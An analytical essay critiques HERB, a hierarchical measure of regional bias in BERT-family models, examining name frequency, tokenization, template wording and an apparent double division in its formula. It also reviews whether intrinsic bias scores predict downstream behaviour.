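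In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) estimated how often each country's name appears in BERT's training text. The frequencies differed greatly and had a correlation of 0.82 with GDP. Since rich and poor countries aren't evenly distributed across the continents, a comparison of Africa with Europe could partly reflect how often people write about each continent's countries.

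The size of this effect in practice is harder to determine. Kaneko and Bollegala left the sentence visible partly to reduce the influence of frequency, and a model should find a rare name easier to predict when it can see it. They reported that the new score reduced the problem but did not claim that it eliminated it. The subtraction of 1 in these examples is invented, and the true figure for most names is probably smaller.

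### How many tokens a name takes

Rare names also tend to take more tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's tokenizer has a single token for each of 134 countries, including Uzbekistan, but splits Grenada into three and Eswatini into at least four. The frequency of a name explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens.

Splitting a word can raise its score. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) shows this with "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". When a researcher hides only one piece at a time, the other two make the hidden one easy to guess, even if the word is unexpected in that sentence. The pseudo-log-likelihood of the test sentences therefore tended to rise with their length, although longer sentences should generally be less likely.

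Kauf and Ivanova proposed also hiding all later pieces of the same word. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a grammar test from 85.4% to 86.7%, a small gain on a test whose sentence pairs are closely matched. They didn't test the visible-sentence score that HERB uses. Under that score, every token is visible to the model, so a split name gains no special advantage from being partly visible, but its easily predicted pieces still count toward the average.

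Averaging over tokens can itself favour words that are split into several tokens. *BEAR* (2024), a test of factual knowledge in language models, found that averaging the log-probabilities of a statement's tokens usually gave worse results than adding them up, and it recommended adding them. The last pieces of "souvenir" are so easy to predict that the word's average can exceed that of "gift", which is a single token.

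This objection is weaker for HERB than it looks. If every description were one token long, all of a country's sentences would have the same number of tokens, and scaling would cancel the division by |S|. The cancellation fails only because descriptions differ in length. Suppose a country has a one-token name, and its sentences have total log-probabilities of −5 with a one-token description and −7 with a three-token description. If these sentences have five and seven tokens, both averages are −1. Suppose another country has a four-token name whose extra tokens are almost certain. Its totals are nearly the same, but its sentences have eight and ten tokens, so the averages are −5/8 ≈ −0.63 and −7/10 = −0.70. After scaling, the two countries are 0.057 apart only because one name has more tokens.

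First names provide some evidence that the number of tokens matters for real associations. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) gave a BERT model multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and varied the name of the person involved. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a certain word, such as "violent". Each name's list of these rates over many words closely resembles HERB's descriptive vector.

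They then took two groups of names, calculated a centroid for each group from three randomly chosen names, and assigned every name to the nearer centroid. If the model treated the groups alike, about half the assignments would be right. For most pairs of groups, nearly all were right, even when the groups had the same race and gender and differed only in number of tokens. Names with the same number of tokens also separated by race, so tokenization didn't explain all of the separation. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

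*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found a similar effect in newer models. The study compared 200 pairs of first names with similar frequency, length and demographic associations, where one name was a single token and the other was two or three. Averaged over three models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, the single-token names had stronger internal associations with words for competence in a hiring prompt, but also with words such as "worried" and "ill" in a medical one. This suggests that being a single token isn't simply an advantage or a disadvantage for a name. The hiring and medical differences both reversed at the models' final output.

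Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization causes these differences, because they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. Neither study used place names, but both suggest that HERB could place two countries apart because of how the tokenizer handles their names.

### How the wording of the template matters

HERB uses only one template, and a different one might produce different distances. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) tested how changing templates affects other bias scores on four language tasks. Small edits that preserved a template's meaning changed the scores considerably and sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. Li and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the descriptions, but kept the same template throughout.

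Sentences built from the same template can differ greatly in how easily a model predicts them. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) compared "She is a considerate person" with "She is a concerned person" using pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when a sentence is harder for the model to predict. With BERT-large, the first sentence had a value of 1.8 and the second 13.8. They argue that a bias test shouldn't treat two such sentences as equally informative.

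Shrestha and colleagues used six templates and a statistical model that separates the effect of gender from variation between templates and between trait words. They also gave less weight to sentences that the language model predicted poorly. A version of HERB could do the same for regions, which would reduce the influence of sentences like "People in Norway are assert". It would also show how much of the distance between two countries remains when the wording changes, which can't be measured with a single template.

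### Problems with distances between embeddings

Researchers have studied distance-based bias scores in most detail for embeddings. These scores usually rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, the distance d follows directly from the cosine:

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

HERB's distances are therefore cosine similarities in another form, and some criticisms of cosine-based scores apply to them.

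A well-known score of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether one set of job titles lies closer to male words and another closer to female words. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues proposed two requirements for such scores in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. The highest and lowest possible values should be the same for every model, so that researchers can compare models, and a score should indicate "no bias" only when every word is equally close to all groups.

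WEAT's scores for a single word can't be compared between models, because their range depends on how far apart a model places the male and female words. In *The SAME Score*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024) fixed this by dividing by that distance, which gives a range from −1 to 1 for any model. WEAT's overall score can also be zero even when individual words are biased. In an experiment with a small version of BERT, the overall score was lower for a set of job titles in which the male and female stereotypes were easier to tell apart.

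Sparseness meets these requirements somewhat better. Its possible range doesn't depend on the model, and differences between regions can't cancel out. But a sparseness of zero doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as in the case of regions A and D. And a fixed range doesn't make two models fully comparable if one has scores near −0.02 and the other near −2.

Names also strongly affect embeddings. *What is in a name?* (2025) changed the names of people and countries in film plots. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average cosine similarity between two versions of a plot was 0.779, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.66. The plots were otherwise the same, so a similarity close to 1 would have been more appropriate.

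In BERT's embeddings, rare country names also lie closer together. Zhou and colleagues found that France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. The pattern remained when they put all the names into identical sentences, although frequency explained only about 9% of the variation. The regions in the example with three rare names also moved closer together, without any change in the gaps between descriptions. But the BERT result doesn't show that HERB has the same problem, because HERB's axes are different.

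### Separating the name from the judgement

A researcher could remove the effect of a name by subtracting a region's average score from each of its scores. A's scores of −2.0 and −3.0 average −2.5, so they become 0.5 and −0.5. E's scores of −3.0 and −4.0 also become 0.5 and −0.5, so the distance between A and E falls to zero, as it should.

The researcher would then have to leave out the scaling. B's scores become 0.3 and −0.3, and scaling them to length one would put B at the same point as A, although the gap between "honest" and "shy" is smaller in B. Without scaling, the number of tokens would matter again, so summing the log-probabilities would be better than averaging them. This method also relies on the name lowering every score equally, and it would hide a real tendency of the model to rate all descriptions as unlikely for one country's people.

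A test can also identify places by their coordinates instead of their names. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, had six current models rate the residents of 2,000 places for traits such as intelligence and morality. The models received only a place's coordinates in one version of the test and only its name in another. Coordinates don't carry the associations of a particular word, but a model may fail to link them to the right place. In a separate task, Wongso and colleagues found that coordinates written as text gave the models too little information to classify photographs and satellite images.

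HERB's own template could be used to test how much of the measured spread comes from the regions' names. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) shuffled the words of a text at random, which destroyed the associations between them but kept their frequencies. Some embedding-based scores still showed a male bias in frequent words, so the scores must have produced it. The equivalent for regions would be to replace the 112 descriptions with words that should apply equally everywhere, such as "awake" or "indoors". If the scores of European countries differed almost as much on those words as on "honest" and "treacherous", most of the measured spread would probably come from the countries' names.

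## How are the spreads of smaller regions combined into one score?

HERB arranges regions in four levels: cities, countries, continents and "the Earth". A country's score depends on how far apart its cities lie, a continent's on its countries, and the Earth's on the continents. Li and colleagues also wanted inconsistent judgements of a country's cities to count towards the scores of its continent and the world, so they added to sparseness in two ways. They shifted each region's position towards its sub-regions and gave some pairs of regions more weight than others.

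In the formulas as printed, a region's score depends mainly on how many sub-regions it has, because the formulas divide by the number of pairs a second time. The two additions affect the score much less.

### Shifting a region towards its sub-regions

A region's descriptive vector v comes only from sentences that contain its own name. Cities keep this vector. For every larger region, HERB adds the centroid of its sub-regions, v̄, multiplied by a list of weights α:

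V = v + α ∘ v̄

The symbol ∘ means that the first number in one list multiplies the first number in the other, the second multiplies the second, and so on. There are 112 weights, one for each description. A description gets more weight if the sub-regions differ more on it. Let cᵢ be the average difference between pairs of sub-regions on description i alone. Then

αᵢ = e^(cᵢ) / Σₖ e^(cₖ)

where the sum runs over all 112 descriptions. This operation, called a softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. It responds to the differences between the numbers. From 0 and 2 it produces weights of 0.12 and 0.88, but from 0 and 0.02 it produces 0.495 and 0.505, which is almost an even split.

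HERB's differences are of the second kind. In a vector of length one with 112 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about −0.09. If two cities are 0.07 apart and the distance is spread evenly over the descriptions, they differ by about 0.007 on each. A description on which they differ ten times as much gets only about 7% more weight, so every weight is close to 1/112, or about 0.009.

A country's new position is then roughly its old one plus 0.009 times the centroid of its cities. If two countries are 0.07 apart and the centroids of their cities are also 0.07 apart, the cities can change the distance between the countries by at most about 0.0006, or less than 1%. Multiplying all the weights by 112 would give a country's cities about as much influence as its own name.

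The formula also doesn't use the cities' vectors above the country level. For a continent, it takes the centroid of the countries' original vectors v, not the shifted vectors V, so the cities can affect the Earth's score only through the second addition, the weights on pairs.

### Giving some pairs more weight

For a region with n sub-regions, the score is

C = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ wⱼₖ · ‖Vⱼ − Vₖ‖

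where the sum runs over all pairs of sub-regions j and k. The weight of a pair depends on the scores of its two members:

wⱼₖ = e^(Cⱼ + Cₖ) / Σ e^(Cⱼ′ + Cₖ′)

The sum in the denominator also runs over all pairs, so this is another softmax and the weights add up to one. A pair of countries gets more weight if the model judges the cities in both inconsistently.

Cities have no sub-regions, so Li and colleagues instead score each city by the distance from its vector to the centroid of all the cities in its country. A city that the model judges differently from the others gets a high score, and pairs that include it get more weight.

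If the three invented regions used earlier to illustrate sparseness are the only cities in a country, the centroid of their descriptive vectors is (−0.668, −0.724).

| City | Distance to the centroid |
|---|---|
| A | 0.156 |
| B | 0.080 |
| C | 0.236 |

| Pair | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.078 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.392 | 0.36 |
| B and C | 0.316 | 0.33 |

Multiplying each distance by its weight and adding the results gives 0.270, slightly more than the unweighted average of 0.262. The fraction in front of the sum divides this by three, the number of pairs, so the country's score is 0.090.

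The weights differ a little here because the invented cities lie far apart. Across countries, the weights wrongly favour those with fewer cities. A country with two cities 0.07 apart has one pair and a score of 0.07, while a country with 100 cities at the same average distance has 4,950 pairs and a score of about 0.00001. A pair of two-city countries therefore gets about 15% more weight than a pair of hundred-city countries, although the model judges the cities equally inconsistently in all four.

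The formula is also undefined for a country with a single city, because n(n − 1) is then zero. This probably matters in practice. Li and colleagues took their regions from a Python package whose default list, according to PyPI's *GeonamesCache* page, includes cities of at least 15,000 people. Some small countries and territories may well have only one such city, or none. The paper uses the distance to the centroid for regions without sub-regions, but gives no rule for regions with exactly one.

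### Weighting by the region's name

Li and colleagues also propose a variant in which a pair's weight depends on how likely the model finds the names of the two regions. They have the model score the name alone, with the same average log-probability f that they use for sentences, and replace the scores C in the weights:

zⱼₖ = e^(fⱼ + fₖ) / Σ e^(fⱼ′ + fₖ′)

When a name is one token long, e^f is that token's probability. Suppose a model gives two countries' names a probability of 0.9 each and a third country's name 0.6. The products for the three pairs are 0.81, 0.54 and 0.54, so the weights are 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. Li and colleagues describe this as using the importance that the model has learned for each region. It could also give less weight to countries that people seldom write about, which is odd for a measure of regional bias.

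The choice of weights rarely matters in the results. For BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), the two versions of the overall score differ by at most about 0.3%. For BART, a model that learns by restoring damaged text, the overall score is 0.57 with the first set of weights and 0.87 with the second (both multiplied by 1,000). BART's continent scores hardly change, so the difference must come from the weights on pairs of continents.

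Li and colleagues concluded from the similar results that the shifted vectors V matter more than the weights. But V is almost the same as v, and the two versions mainly share the plain distance between regions and the fraction in front of the sum.

### Dividing by the number of pairs twice

The fraction 2/(n(n − 1)) turns a sum over pairs into an average, which is its job in the formula for sparseness. In the combined score, the weights have already done that job because they add up to one. The fraction divides by the number of pairs a second time. If the weights are equal, the result is

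C = (average distance) / (number of pairs).

If the average distance between sub-regions is 0.07, a region with ten sub-regions has 45 pairs and a score of 0.0016, while a region with fifty has 1,225 pairs and a score of 0.00006. The second score is 27 times smaller, although the model treats the sub-regions just as inconsistently. Even if every pair among the fifty were as far apart as possible, at a distance of 1.41, the score would be only 0.0012, still below the score for the region with ten.

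The formula works against the measure's purpose in one respect. A continent with more countries gives a model more opportunities to be inconsistent, but the formula lowers the continent's score roughly with the square of the number of countries.

The number of sub-regions also affects comparisons between levels. The Earth contains only six or seven continents, fewer sub-regions than any continent has, so the formula should give it the highest score. BERT's overall score is indeed over seven times that of its highest-scoring continent and about 100 times that of Africa. A reader could easily take this as evidence that the model is much more biased between continents than within them.

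### Do the published scores show the second division?

Readers can use the published scores to check whether the program calculated the formula as printed. Li and colleagues report hierarchical scores, which use the full formula, and plain scores, which use sparseness alone. The plain scores should therefore not depend systematically on the number of countries.

With the hierarchy, North America scores 14 times as high as Africa for BERT, 16 times for ALBERT and BART, and 12 times for RoBERTa. Without it, the ratio of North America's score to Africa's is between 0.8 and 1.1. North America, South America and Oceania have the three highest hierarchical scores in every model, in that order. The continent with the highest plain score differs by model: Oceania for BERT, North America for ALBERT, Asia for RoBERTa and South America for BART.

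Li and colleagues count the stable ranking in favour of the hierarchy, and say that the plain measure loses it by removing information about groups of regions. A simpler explanation is the second division. The number of countries on a continent doesn't change between models, so a score that depends mostly on that number will rank the continents the same way for each model.

Their tests with other word lists support the same conclusion. They recalculated ALBERT's scores ten times, each time removing one of the five topics or replacing its words. The ratio of North America's score to Africa's was between 15.6 and 16.3 in all ten cases, compared with 16.0 for the original list. If the ratio reflected what ALBERT associates with people in different countries, it would probably change more when the descriptions change.

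If the second division is real, dividing a plain score by the hierarchical one should give the number of pairs, from which the number of countries follows. Li and colleagues multiplied the printed hierarchical scores by 1,000 but mention no such scaling for the plain ones. After undoing that scaling, the scores for BERT and North America give 0.0413/0.0003185, or about 130 pairs, which is roughly what 17 countries would form. The plain scores were almost certainly not scaled the same way, because the result would then be less than one pair.

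The last column of this table gives the number of countries and territories on a list based on standard country codes.

| Continent, as labelled | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | BART | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 61 | 66 | 68 | 78 | 60 |
| Asia | 55 | 63 | 77 | 60 | 53 |
| Europe | 60 | 64 | 73 | 73 | 52 |
| Oceania | 47 | 46 | 44 | 53 | 26 |
| South America | 30 | 29 | 30 | 46 | 14 |
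| North America | 17 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 41 |

The first three rows fit the list fairly well for BERT and less well for the other models. The last three don't fit at all, and a different choice of territories wouldn't fix this. No ordinary list has about 30 countries in South America. Leaving out all the territories would reduce North America to 23, which is closer to 17, but it would also reduce South America to 12 and Oceania to 14, even further from the figures in the table.

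### Are three of the columns in the wrong order?

The implied numbers in the last three rows are about 46, 30 and 18 for BERT and its two relatives, while the real numbers are 26, 14 and 41. If the real numbers are reordered as 41, 26 and 14, both sequences decrease. This order would result if the Oceania column held the results for North America, the South America column held those for Oceania, and the North America column held those for South America.

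The order is also alphabetical by two-letter continent code: AF, AS, EU, NA, OC, SA. The published tables instead use AF, AS, EU, OC, SA, NA. If a program output the results alphabetically, a mistake in the last three headings alone could have produced the published tables.

Multiplying each hierarchical score by the number of pairs tests this more directly, since it should recover the average distance between countries. For BERT, the results are:

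| Continent, as labelled | With the printed headings | With the last three reordered | Plain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Asia | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| Europe | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| Oceania | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| South America | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| North America | 0.261 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

With the printed headings, the countries of North America would be 27 times as far apart as those of South America, and more than six times as far apart as the plain score indicates. With the headings reordered, all six distances are between 0.029 and 0.040. The other three models show the same pattern.

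This makes a mix-up likely, though it is only inferred from the numbers. If the labels were mixed up, South America, which has the fewest countries, has the highest published score, and the finding about North America reflects a labelling error as well as the error in the formula. Otherwise, the region lists must be very unusual.

Neither the paper nor the descriptions of its software answer this question. The paper's appendices list the descriptive words but not the regions. GeonamesCache provides separate lists of continents, countries and cities, but its page gives no totals by continent. The project's GitHub page names one script for the hierarchical scores and another for the plain ones, but doesn't give the number of regions each uses. Running the first script and printing the number of countries next to each continent's score could answer the question in an afternoon.

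Some of the gap would remain even with the headings corrected. The recovered distances for BERT are 4% to 30% below the plain scores, and two of those for RoBERTa are less than half the plain scores. Neither the tiny shift towards the sub-regions nor the almost equal weights can account for this. The two sets of scores may cover different places. Li and colleagues say that the plain version treats all regions as on the same level and puts them into one cluster, which could mean that it mixes cities with countries. If cities lie further apart than countries, the plain scores would be higher. The program may also handle countries with one city or none in some way that the paper doesn't mention.

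### Averaging only once

The simplest correction is to remove the fraction and keep the weights:

C = Σ wⱼₖ · ‖Vⱼ − Vₖ‖

This is a weighted average, so if every pair is 0.07 apart, the score is 0.07 whether there are ten sub-regions or fifty. Keeping the fraction but using weights that average one, instead of adding up to one, would have the same effect. The choice of regions would still matter, but a long list would no longer guarantee a low score.

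If the reordered headings are right, the differences between continents nearly disappear. ALBERT's average distances for the six continents would range from 0.047 to 0.059, so the highest would be about 1.3 times the lowest instead of 16 times. Africa would rank first for BERT and Oceania for ALBERT, but with differences this small, a few changes to the list of countries could alter the ranking.

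A single average would also put all levels on the same scale. ALBERT's overall score would be about 0.07 with seven continents and 0.05 with six, close to the figures for the countries within a continent. The apparent large gap between the Earth and its continents arises because the Earth's score is divided by 15 or 21 pairs and a continent's by up to 1,770.

Removing the fraction doesn't make the hierarchy work. The softmax would still give almost equal weights to scores as small as 0.05 and 0.07, and the shift towards the sub-regions would still be less than 1%. A continent's score would be little more than the sparseness of its countries, so a model could judge the cities inside each country very inconsistently without raising the continent's score.

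A standard statistical way to combine levels avoids this by splitting the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part between groups and a part within them. In the earlier example, the countries of continent A score 2 and 8, and both countries of continent B score 5. The overall mean is 5, and the squared distances from it are 9, 9, 0 and 0, so the total variance is 4.5. Both continents average 5, so the variance between them is 0. The variances within them are 9 and 0, which average 4.5.

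If both countries of A scored 2 and both countries of B scored 8, the total would be 9, all of it between the continents. The two parts add up to the total as long as each continent is weighted by its number of countries. The same method works for squared distances between descriptive vectors, and a researcher can repeat it for cities within countries. Inconsistency among cities would then add in full to the total, and the separate parts would show at which level the model is inconsistent.

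## What did the regional measure find, and does it predict behaviour?

Li and colleagues published HERB's results in 2022 for four models that much larger chat models have since superseded. For each model, they reported an overall score and a plain score that ignores the hierarchy.

| Model | Overall score (× 1,000) | Plain score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 3.30 | 0.074 |
| RoBERTa | 3.23 | 0.100 |
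| BERT | 2.32 | 0.045 |
| BART | 0.57 | 0.019 |

ALBERT ranks first by 2% when the score includes the hierarchy, and RoBERTa ranks first by a third when it doesn't. BERT is third and BART last on both scores.

The second division by the number of pairs distorts the continent scores but does little harm to the overall score, because every model judged the same regions. However, the shift towards sub-regions is tiny and the weights on pairs are nearly equal, so the overall score depends almost entirely on sentences that name a continent, such as "People in Europe are honest". Countries and cities barely affect it, although HERB's purpose was to include them.

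RoBERTa and BART were trained on the same text and are similar in size, but RoBERTa's overall score is almost six times BART's. Li and colleagues suggest that BART has less regional bias because its training included putting rearranged text back in order. They didn't test this, and comparing four models that differ in several ways can't show whether it's right. Another possible explanation is that the sentence score works differently in BART, which isn't a masked model like the other three.

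### Changing the descriptions

The ten altered word lists that Li and colleagues tried on ALBERT also show how much its overall score depends on the descriptions. The score was 3.30 with the original list.

| Topic changed | Score without the topic | Score with similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Intelligence | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| Appearance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Strength | 2.94 | 3.26 |
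| Morality | 3.40 | 3.46 |

Removing either strength or intelligence lowered the score, so the researchers concluded that ALBERT had learned more bias about these topics. Only the result for strength stands out, because removing intelligence lowered the score by 0.3%, less than the 2.7% drop from replacing the intelligence words with similar ones.

The replacements changed the score by 5% at most, so it doesn't depend on a few particular words, at least for this model and template. The score could still reflect something other than bias, because all ten versions used the same region names and any effect of rare names or split tokens would have remained. Several of the changes were also larger than ALBERT's lead of 0.08 over RoBERTa. Li and colleagues didn't recalculate RoBERTa's score, so a slightly different list might have reversed the order of the two models.

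### Training BERT on its own stereotypes

Another experiment tested whether the score rises when a model learns more stereotypes. For each of the 112 descriptions, Li and colleagues took the 20 sentences with the highest sentence scores, for a total of 2,240. They hid the region in each sentence and trained BERT to fill it in, going through the set 20 times. The overall score and the continent scores rose as training went on.

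A measure of regional bias should pass this test, because the training strengthens links between particular regions and particular descriptions. A flat score would have been a serious problem for HERB. But the test can't show that the score responds only to bias, because there was no comparison with harmless sentences.

The choice of sentences makes this more of a concern. Li and colleagues call the sentences toxic but selected them by likelihood, and the descriptions include "honest" and "punctual". Some regions may also have appeared under many descriptions because their names are easy to predict. Training on these sentences would make those names more likely whatever the description.

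This could change HERB's score without any new stereotype, because shifting all of a region's sentence scores moves its descriptive vector, as a rare name does. A useful control would train BERT on sentences that pair every region equally often with every description. If the score rose just as much, something other than stereotypes would be raising it.

### Adding a country to a review or a forum post

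Li and colleagues also looked for regional bias in two practical tasks. They used two publicly available models, each fine-tuned (trained further) for one task. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified forum posts as hateful or harmless. The researchers added "The cast is from [region]" to the start of each review and "I am from [region]" to the start of each post.

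Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, from 0.928 to 0.927. On hate speech it fell from 0.881 to 0.843, or about 18 more mistakes among 478 posts. This fall isn't good evidence of regional bias, because Li and colleagues didn't test an added sentence without a region, such as "I am writing from home", which might have lowered accuracy just as much.

The differences between countries are better evidence, since only the country's name changes. "I am from Ireland" lowered the probability of hate speech for 430 of the 478 posts, while "I am from Uganda" raised it for 327. On average, the probability fell by 3.4 percentage points for Ireland and rose by 2.0 for Uganda. For film reviews, the gap between Ireland and Syria was only 0.7 points.

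Part of the effect comes from how a place is named. "I am from Irapuato" raised the probability for 80 posts, and "I am from Irapuato, Mexico" raised it for 247, although both refer to the same city.

### Does HERB's ranking match the changes in labels?

These two tests used models that HERB hadn't scored. To compare the score with behaviour, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, RoBERTa, BERT and BART on the hate-speech task and counted how often the added sentence changed a post's label. The figures are percentages of all posts, averaged over countries.

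| Model | HERB overall score | Harmless to hateful | Hateful to harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 3.30 | 1.79 | 4.73 | 6.52 |
| RoBERTa | 3.23 | 0.33 | 4.94 | 5.27 |
| BART | 0.57 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 2.31 |
| BERT | 2.32 | 0.07 | 1.36 | 1.44 |

Li and colleagues say that the two rankings are similar, so HERB can serve as a reference for potential bias in fine-tuned models. The total ranks the models ALBERT, RoBERTa, BART, BERT, which differs from HERB's ranking only in the order of the last two. The rank correlation is 0.8, but with only four models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). For changes from harmless to hateful, the correlation is only 0.4.

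Another problem is that the total measures how much the added sentence affects a model, not how differently the model treats countries. A model that changed the same 30 labels for every country would have a high total but no regional inconsistency.

Li and colleagues also give the averages without Ireland and without Mexico, which allows a better comparison for those two countries. For BERT, 1.3645% of posts changed from hateful to harmless on average, or 1.3632% without Ireland. With about 250 countries and territories, Ireland's figure must be 1.3645 + 249 × 0.0013 ≈ 1.69%, which is 8 of the 478 posts. Repeating the calculation for both countries, all four models and both directions gives 16 post counts, each within about 0.1 of a whole number, so the method appears to work.

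| Model | Net fall in hateful labels, Ireland | Net fall, Mexico | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| BERT | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| BART | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gaps fit HERB's ranking, with a tie at the top. They are better evidence than the totals that HERB predicts behaviour, but they are still weak evidence because they cover only two countries, and BERT and BART differ by only two posts. Repeating the calculation for every country would be a much stronger test, and it would need only predictions that Li and colleagues had already collected.

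### Do other internal scores predict behaviour?

Researchers call a score taken from the model itself intrinsic, and a score of its behaviour in a task extrinsic. They have disagreed for years about whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones.

Early evidence mostly suggested that bias measured in word embeddings does not predict behaviour. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) raised and lowered the bias in word embeddings, then used them to build systems that either detected hate speech or worked out which person a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, scores on the embedding test WEAT did not reliably correlate with bias in the finished systems.

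One possible reason was that the two scores used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or no correlation for hate speech. The hate-speech result casts some doubt on HERB's claim to predict behaviour, which is based on a hate-speech task.

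In the study closest to HERB, *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) examined 19 models, including versions of ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. They calculated the variance of each model's scores across groups, such as races or religions, both within the model and when the model was used for a task, then checked whether the two variances were correlated. Few of the correlations were significantly positive. Between the log-probability bias score and one test of hate-speech detection, the correlation was 0.73 for race, 0.10 for gender and −0.38 for religion. They didn't test regions, and these figures give little basis for predicting the result.

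A close variant of HERB's sentence score has also done poorly. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) tested the version that gives more weight to the tokens a model attends to, comparing its ranking of 28 masked models with rankings from three measures of gender bias in use. The comparison used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before fine-tuning, τ was −0.20, 0.24 and 0.30. Even at 0.30, the two rankings agreed on only about 65% of pairs. HERB and the total label changes agree on a larger share, five of six pairs, but six pairs are very few.

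Fine-tuning may explain some of this. Kaneko and colleagues reduced the gender bias in their models, but it returned during fine-tuning because the training examples and their labels were also biased. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on posts from a white supremacist forum, which could easily have given the models new associations with countries.

Results also depend on what researchers compare. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal scores correlated strongly with gender bias in predicting people's occupations, while others correlated less. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one internal score with non-toxic and toxic ones, its correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the internal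 score and the task used different sets of sentences. HERB's template has little in common with forum posts, so a weak relationship would not be surprising.

Some harms may be unrelated to a model's associations, even in principle. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) distinguishes how a model represents a group from how well it works for that group's members. In its thought experiment, people in the south use "northern" as an insult. A model that learns this has a bias against northerners, but removing the association makes it worse at understanding southerners and no better at understanding northerners. Cabello et al. also tested 13 models and found no correlation between gender associations and the gap in performance for men and women. HERB could at best predict how a model treats text about Mexicans,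 and would be little help in predicting how well it serves Mexican users.

### Comparing models, or comparing groups within one model

The strongest evidence for prediction comes from comparing the same bias score before and after a model is given a task in a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores in four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, measuring how much more often each model linked each of 40 occupations to "he" than to "she". The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. An earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found a strong correlation even when the prompt told the model to be fair. For nationality, which is closer to HERB's subject, *Bias after Prompting* found a weaker correlation of at least 0.42.

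These correlations compare occupations or groups within one model. They mean that a model that links nurses to women internally will probably do so in its answers too, but not that the model with the highest internal score will be the most biased in use. Llama 3 8B had the highest average bias of the four models before prompting, at 36.9%, but came third when the prompt included worked examples, at 25.7%. The rank correlation across the four models was only 0.4.

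HERB ranks models, but its data might be better suited to comparing countries within one model. A researcher could check whether the names of countries that score high for "treacherous" also raise the probability of hate speech. That would give about 250 data points instead of four.

A correlation also can't show that internal bias causes the behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2025) tested for a causal link by changing the bias. The researchers retrained three small models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income and credit risk, and fairness between men and women improved in 23 of 27 comparisons.

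Internal bias therefore seems to have some effect on decisions, but many of the improvements were small. Llama's internal gap fell by almost 90%, but the difference between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. On credit risk, the difference in favourable predictions rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

Recent chat models can show a strong association that doesn't carry over to their decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight models Chilean surnames and had them divide 100 points among universities or schools of different status. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 54 more. The models then scored applicants who differed only in name for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.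 For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the average score difference between elite and common surnames was at most about 0.05 points.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. But the near-zero effects in individual models are much more certain. In five of the eight, Abdullah X rules out an average effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

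The task probably matters here. These applicants came with relevant evidence, and the model scored each one separately. In the hiring test by Di and colleagues, the model was given only the candidates' home regions. An association that doesn't affect scores like these could still determine a choice based on region alone.

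## What do other measures of spread show, up to current chat models?

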